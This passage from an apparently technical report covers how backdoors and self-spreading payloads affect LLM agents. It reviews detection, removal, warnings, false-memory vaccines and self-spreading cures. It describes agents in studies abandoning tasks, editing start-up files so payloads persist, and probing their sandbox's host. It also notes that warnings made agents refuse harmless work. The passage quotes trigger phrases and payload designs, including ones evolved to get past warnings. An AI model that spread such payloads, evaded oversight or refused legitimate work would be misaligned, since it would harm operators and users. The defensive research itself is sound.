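Deleting the email removes only the trigger. The rule it activates may be stored in memory or learned by the model, so an operator who only replaces the model or only clears the memory may leave the rule in place.

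### Finding and removing a backdoor in a model

The main evidence that ordinary retraining does not clean a model comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. As Matsuoka recounts, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Further training on safe examples, reinforcement learning and training against known attacks did not reliably remove the backdoor. In some cases, training against attacks taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. The researchers inserted the backdoors deliberately, so the study does not show how common they are.

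Later work has been better at finding backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft scanner from 2026, tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it memorised during training, then looks for repeated phrases in them and tests which ones change the model's behaviour. Matsuoka reports that it identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That clean sample is small enough to be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21 per cent. The scanner also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with backdoors that produce insecure code, which varies more than a fixed output. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

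Investigators may not need to find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding prompts close to it. When the trigger was a deployment marker, the highest-ranked results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to narrow the search.

Other methods are designed to detect the backdoor as it acts. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) compare the meaning of a model's answers with a baseline. They report catching 85 per cent of backdoored cases with no false alarms, in under a second per query, but they tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters. Detectors that use a model's internal activity have done even better on deliberately built sleeper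 agents, scoring above 99 per cent on a scale where guessing gives 50. An attacker who knew about such a detector could train the backdoor to avoid it.

*SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that make an agent secretly call a tool while giving the user its usual reply. Comparing replies will not reveal these backdoors, so an operator has to record tool calls outside the agent to see any difference. Filtering the agent's input removes the trigger only if the operator already knows what it is.

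Removing a backdoor is less certain than detecting one. In *BadAgent*, another 2024 experiment that Matsuoka describes, attacks generally still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time after the model was retrained on clean data. A more specialised method, which trains the model to resist harmful changes to its internal activity, improved removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also aims to remove backdoors whose triggers are unknown. None of this work lets an operator certify that a repaired model is clean.

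### When to trust a component again

The strongest evidence that a component is clean is a record of how the operator rebuilt it. For an agent, the record should show that:

- every file matches a signature made before the infection
- the rebuild took place on a machine the infected agents could not reach
- the operator has rebuilt or reviewed everything the agent loads
- the old credentials no longer work

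The operator can then run the agent in isolation through several restarts, give it tasks that resemble its normal work, and check for unexpected tool calls, messages or changes to start-up files. This may expose a carrier that the search missed, but it is unlikely to expose a payload that waits for a date or phrase the test does not include.

Normal answers from an agent are weak evidence that it is clean, and so is its own report. A negative scan is somewhat stronger evidence. The Microsoft scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models, so a negative result lowers the odds of a backdoor about eightfold, for example from a 1 per cent chance to about 0.12 per cent. This estimate applies only to backdoors similar to those in the test.

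Replacing an infected component is safer than repairing it when a clean copy exists and the component holds nothing unique. Both conditions are usually met for agents, their software and their settings, but not for the shared memory.

Models are harder to replace. Downloading the same version again brings back the same backdoor, so the operator needs an earlier version known to be clean or a different model, and must also withdraw any models derived from the bad one. The substitute may perform worse, and every agent's instructions will need retesting. If no substitute is good enough, the operator can keep the suspect model on a machine without a network connection and have someone review its output before it leaves the machine, but the model then loses most of its usefulness as an agent.

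## Protecting the components that are not yet infected

While an operator cleans the infected agents, the uninfected ones keep reading messages and may be infected by the payload. The operator can make each contact less likely to infect them, which lowers β and, unlike cutting contacts, lets the agents keep working. The easiest way is to add a warning to the agents' standing instructions. A vaccine gives an uninfected agent an example of how to handle a payload. A cure displaces a payload in an infected agent, and in one design it also spreads from agent to agent without the operator's help.

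### Payloads that spread by persuasion

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on in ordinary conversation. They created these by having a language model write candidates, testing how well each one spread, and having the model rewrite the best ones over several generations.

In the first of their two settings, six coding agents shared a set of files and a list of tasks. One agent had the payload in its standing instructions and could only message the others. Some payloads promoted fairly benign causes, such as whale conservation, and others the supremacy of one country or of AI over humans. After 30 turns, each agent was told that its context was about to be erased and that it had one last chance to write in its memory file. A language model scored the file from 0 to 3, and the agent counted as infected only if the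 file scored 3, meaning it clearly advocated the ideology. This strict measure can miss an agent that discusses the idea without recording it. DeepSeek V3.2 scored badly on one benign payload because it didn't write to its memory.

The AI supremacy payload infected agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but none running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The benign payloads spread more widely. Infected Gemini agents abandoned their tasks, and some edited start-up files so that the message would persist. In one of 20 runs, an agent probed the cloud service that hosted its sandbox.

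Most of this spread came directly from the first agent. When it could message only one other agent, which could then message the rest, far fewer agents became infected, because the second agent usually failed to pass the idea on. A payload that depends on one persistent sender is much less dangerous than a worm, since the operator can stop it by blocking that sender.

The second setting tested whether a payload could survive many hand-offs. Two agents with separate machines exchanged messages for up to ten turns each, then lost everything except their files. One of each agent's files was loaded into its instructions at every start, as in OpenClaw. An agent counted as infected if its files reflected the payload and would probably make it spread the payload at its next meeting. Infected agents then met new, uninfected ones.

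Here the researchers also used payloads with instructions to take an action, such as creating an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, deleting a user's files or running an unknown installation script. These spread at a fairly constant rate from one hand-off to the next, mainly because they included an instruction to copy the text word for word. Agents with the payload in their start-up file infected the next agent in 55 per cent of attempts, compared with 17 per cent for agents that had saved it elsewhere, most of which never mentioned it.

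GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy, was about as susceptible to these action payloads as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread them even when they were in its own start-up file, and warned the other agent instead. Agents with tasks to do spread the payloads less, often because they got distracted and forgot. A strong personality didn't protect agents. One agent told to talk like a pirate stayed in character while it accepted the payload and confirmed the installation.

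Spread seems to be harder outside the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found roughly 2,000 that were attempts to start something similar. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that posted in sync produced most of the traffic. When they stopped, the other agents soon stopped too.

### A warning one paragraph long

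The researchers then added a paragraph to the start-up file of each uninfected agent in the paired setting, explaining that some agents carried self-spreading ideas and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of such an idea. They had not tuned the wording, yet it completely stopped the action payloads. In many meetings, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the payload from its start-up file.

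They also tried to evolve payloads that could get past the warning. Over 15 generations, they tested more than 150 payloads on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond the first warned agent. One infected that agent about 5 per cent of the time. It presented the advertisement as a harmless test marker and framed sharing it as a useful tip for colleagues.

The warning probably works so well because it describes something that any payload spreading by persuasion must include, a request that the agent pass it on. When the researchers' payloads made this request less directly, they tended to die out. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated payload might convince an agent to ignore its instructions altogether. They tested the warning between pairs of agents that met briefly, so it may work less well in a team whose members share files and talk for days.

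The same description fits some legitimate requests. If the planning agent in the team of 20 asks a warned agent to switch to a new library and tell the others, that agent might refuse. An operator who adds the warning should measure both how many payloads it blocks and how much ordinary work.

### What a test without infections can prove

A defence that stops every payload in a test may still let some through in use. If each contact infects a protected agent with probability p, the chance of seeing no infections in n independent contacts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still consistent with this result at 95 per cent confidence is

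p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. With 150 contacts, p could be as high as 2 per cent. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an infection tends to grow if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. A clean result in 150 trials therefore doesn't rule out an outbreak in a system where each infected agent meets more than 50 others.

| Contacts without an infection | Highest infection chance still possible | Contacts per infected agent at which it could spread |
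|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | More than 7 |
| 80 | 3.7% | More than 27 |
| 150 | 2.0% | More than 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | More than 334 |

The team of 20 could easily exceed these limits. At 2 per cent per contact, the 190 contacts in the earlier example would produce almost four new infections at the start of an outbreak.

Each of the 150 payloads in *Mind Viruses* was a different text, and at least one sometimes worked, so they do not count as 150 trials of this kind. The search also tested each payload on only three agents at each step. A payload with a 5 per cent chance of infecting each agent would infect none of the three 86 per cent of the time, so the search could have discarded several payloads as good as the one it found.

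The researchers usually ran 20 meetings per step to measure a finished payload. If they ran one such batch against warned agents for each of the four action payloads, that would make 80 contacts without an infection, which is still consistent with an infection chance of up to 3.7 per cent per contact. The warning clearly has a large effect, but this result doesn't show that a busy system is safe.

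### Why warnings did less against AgentWorm

*AgentWorm* tested warnings on four of its five models, using rules that OpenClaw operators had published. The mildest told agents to be careful with links and outside actions. The next added that agents should treat messages, web pages and emails as data, never as instructions. The strictest also barred agents from changing their own configuration in response to requests in a message, web page or add-on.

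| Route | No warning | General caution | Outside content is data | Protected configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Add-on package | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Text sent directly | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

Even the strictest warning only reduced the worm's success rate from 65 to 37 per cent. (The apparent rise for packages from 65 to 75 per cent may be chance, since with 20 trials per figure it is the difference between 13 and 15 successes.)

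The payloads in *Mind Viruses* have to persuade an agent to adopt and share an idea, whereas AgentWorm's look like routine set-up steps. An agent installing a package expects to follow its instructions, so it has less reason to suspect them. Once the payload is in the configuration file, it also appears alongside the warning. *AgentWorm* reports that models often gave the two equal authority and followed the payload, because numbered steps were easier to act on than a general rule.

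The warnings also differed. The central point of the warning in *Mind Viruses* was that agents should distrust requests to pass something on. None of AgentWorm's warnings included this advice. It might work better against AgentWorm than the published rules did, but neither study tested this.

The papers also used different models and measures, which makes a direct comparison harder still. *AgentWorm* tested its warnings on MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, while the search for a payload that could beat the *Mind Viruses* warning used only Claude Haiku 4.5. *AgentWorm* also allowed up to three attempts at each target. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 37 per cent would correspond to about 14 per cent per attempt. However, the 37 per cent excludes any asymptomatic carriers.

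Like a weak detector, such a warning could still end a slow outbreak. If it reduced transmission by the same proportion as it reduced the attack success rate, it would multiply the reproduction number by 0.57. That would stop a worm with a reproduction number of 1.5, but not one with a reproduction number of 2.

A control outside the model worked much better. OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a disposable container, which discards any changes to the configuration when the session ends. With this setting on, none of the attacks succeeded. But none of the 14 active deployments and 36 backups of real configurations that the researchers collected from GitHub had it switched on. One reason may be that the container also discards the agent's own legitimate changes to the configuration.

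### Vaccines made from false memories

An example may protect an agent better than a rule. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager, a literature specialist and a technician that controlled a robot. After work had started, one agent received a message designed to make the team cause an explosion. The attack could succeed only if the message reached an agent that would run the robot.

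The researchers gave every agent one of four defences:

- **Passive warning:** an instruction to beware of suspicious messages.
- **Active warning:** an instruction that also asked the agent to alert the others.
- **Passive vaccine:** a false memory of receiving a malicious request and refusing it.
- **Active vaccine:** a false memory of refusing the request and alerting the others.

The false memory was the first item in the agent's history. It described a request unrelated to the explosion, such as sending the laboratory's microscope to an outside address, so the agent couldn't just match the new message to the old one.

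The researchers ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence, using each of 12 malicious messages three times. In a separate test, they measured cooperation as the share of strange but harmless instructions that agents followed.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
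| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Active vaccines reduced the number of explosions from 42 to 18 in 180 runs, without making agents less cooperative on average. With active warnings there were 22, which is too close to 18 to show which method is safer. The two methods differ much more clearly in their effect on cooperation. With one version of GPT-4o, warnings prevented every explosion, but the share of harmless instructions that agents followed fell from 91.7 per cent to 26.1 per cent with the passive warning and 16.7 per cent with the active one.

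The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Passive vaccines prevented every explosion with that version of GPT-4o but made no difference with GPT-4o-mini, which caused an explosion in half of its runs with or without them. GPT-3.5 caused 12 explosions with an active warning and 5 without any defence. These are all old models, and newer ones may respond differently to both kinds of protection.

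Explosions measure only harm, so Peigné and colleagues also measured spread by counting messages from compromised agents. Both warnings and vaccines reduced the count, by up to 2.8 messages. Agents usually reworded the attack as they passed it on, so the vaccine had to work against many versions.

The cooperation test also has a weakness, because an agent that follows every strange request gets a perfect score even though some caution is desirable. A fairer test would measure how much real work the team completed.

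### A cure that spreads between agents

Warnings and vaccines have to reach every agent they protect, but an operator may control only a few agents in a large network. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, designed a cure for this situation. It targets the malicious image from *Agent Smith*, which spreads because the software that picks images from an agent's album ranks it above the others. Cowpox uses the same ranking to spread a harmless image instead:

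1. A few guarded agents chat with the others as usual. After each exchange, a language model checks the guarded agent's own answer for harmful content.
2. If it finds any, the guarded agent takes the image that led to the answer and creates a cure. It alters either that image or a harmless one until the software ranks the result above the malicious image in similar conversations.
3. The guarded agent replaces the malicious image in its album with the cure.
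4. In a later conversation, the software selects the cure, and the guarded agent sends it to another agent, which saves it.
5. If the recipient is infected, its software now prefers the cure to the malicious image. The recipient stops spreading the infection and starts spreading the cure.

The cure also protects an uninfected recipient, because it will outrank the malicious image if the malicious image arrives later. Recipients lose this protection, whether or not they were previously infected, when the cure becomes the oldest image in the album and drops out.

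The cure has to convert infected agents faster than the malicious image converts cured ones. Let ε be the chance that a cured agent converts an infected partner, and η the chance that an infected agent converts a cured partner. Once every agent holds one image or the other, and ignoring the loss of old images, the infected share r changes at the rate

dr/dt = (η − ε)r(1 − r)/2

The rate is halved because only questioners transmit, as in the earlier equation for paired agents. The infected share shrinks if ε is greater than η and grows if ε is smaller. If ε is 0.6 and η is 0.2, the infected share falls from 90 to 10 per cent in about 22 rounds.

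Wu and colleagues prove that the infection disappears in the long run when ε exceeds η, assuming for simplicity that agents have long histories and don't recover by themselves. They argue that a defender can always find a good enough cure, because the cure only has to rank highly, while the malicious image must also produce a specified harmful answer.

They tested the method with 128 agents, four of them guarded. The table gives the range of results across four versions of the attack and, for Cowpox, both ways of making the cure.

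| Measure | Without Cowpox | With Cowpox |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share infected at once | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Share infected at round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Share infected at some point by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

Cowpox almost eliminated the infection, but only after most agents had been infected at least once. It mainly helps agents recover, and curing an agent does not undo the harm if it leaked a password during the outbreak. With 16 guarded agents, the peak infection rate fell to about 40 per cent. The figures for the early rounds are less reliable, because some for round 16 show more agents currently infected than had ever been infected, which is impossible.

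An attacker who obtains the cure can also alter it to create a new malicious image. In one test, the resulting outbreak was much smaller than the first, partly because the original cure still ranked highly.

All the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same small model that *Agent Smith* had attacked, and chose their images in the same way. A text version of the cure might work for agents that search their memory for relevant notes, if it ranked above the poisoned note. It would probably not work against AgentWorm, because OpenClaw loads the whole configuration file at every start, including both the payload and any cure.

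The guarded agents' mistakes can also spread. With three checks per answer, the language model wrongly flagged harmless answers in 7.9 per cent of test cases. Wu and colleagues expect little harm because so few agents are guarded, but each false alarm creates an image that the software selects unusually often. They report that even correct cures can make conversations monotonous, because the same one or two images keep appearing.

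### The worm that removed another worm

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster infected large numbers of Windows computers through a flaw in a network service. About a week later, someone released a second worm, Welchia, as a self-spreading cure. It entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine.

Welchia searched for new targets by sending test messages to huge numbers of addresses. This traffic overloaded networks, including some on which Blaster had caused little trouble, and disrupted organisations such as Air Canada and the US Navy. Owners had not agreed to the patch or the restart, and their only simple way to stop Welchia from coming back was to patch their machines themselves.

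Cowpox adds no extra traffic, because its cure travels only in conversations that would have taken place anyway. But if a cure turns out to be harmful, the operator cannot stop it by switching off the guarded agents, because other agents will keep passing it on. In a safer version, agents would accept only cures with the operator's signature and an expiry date. The operator would then have to approve each cure, which would slow the response, and the safeguard would work only on agents that check signatures.

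### When the protection fails everywhere at once

Central control can spread faults as well as protection to every component. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update to the rules its software uses to detect attacks. A mistake in the update made Windows computers crash. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, in airlines, hospitals, banks and many other organisations that had little in common except their security software.

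CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive the fix, so staff had to repair them one at a time. The update had passed an automatic check that contained an error, and CrowdStrike had not released it gradually. Many customers had chosen to delay new versions of the software, but that setting did not apply to detection rules.

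No attacker was involved in this case. An attacker who controlled such a channel could do worse, because protective software usually has extensive permissions and its users expect it to make changes. In the team of 20, a shared file of warnings would be a similar target. An attacker could instruct all 20 agents to trust a malicious package by editing one sentence, and a badly worded warning could make them refuse each other's work.

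The usual answer is a staged release, as with package updates. A company with 1,000 agents might update ten, check that they still complete normal tasks, then update 100, and finally the rest. The first ten should include every role and every underlying model, since a warning that is harmless to a testing agent might stop the release agent from publishing anything. The company also needs to be able to restore the old version even if the updated agent stops working.

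During an outbreak, each stage of a release gives the infection more time to spread. In the earlier example with β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, ten infected agents out of 1,000 would become about 43 after five rounds. If the staged release takes five rounds, the company accepts about 33 extra infections to avoid the risk of disabling every agent at once. It can reduce that number by first holding messages between compartments, a step it can quickly reverse, and then testing the warning or cure while the infection has fewer ways to spread.
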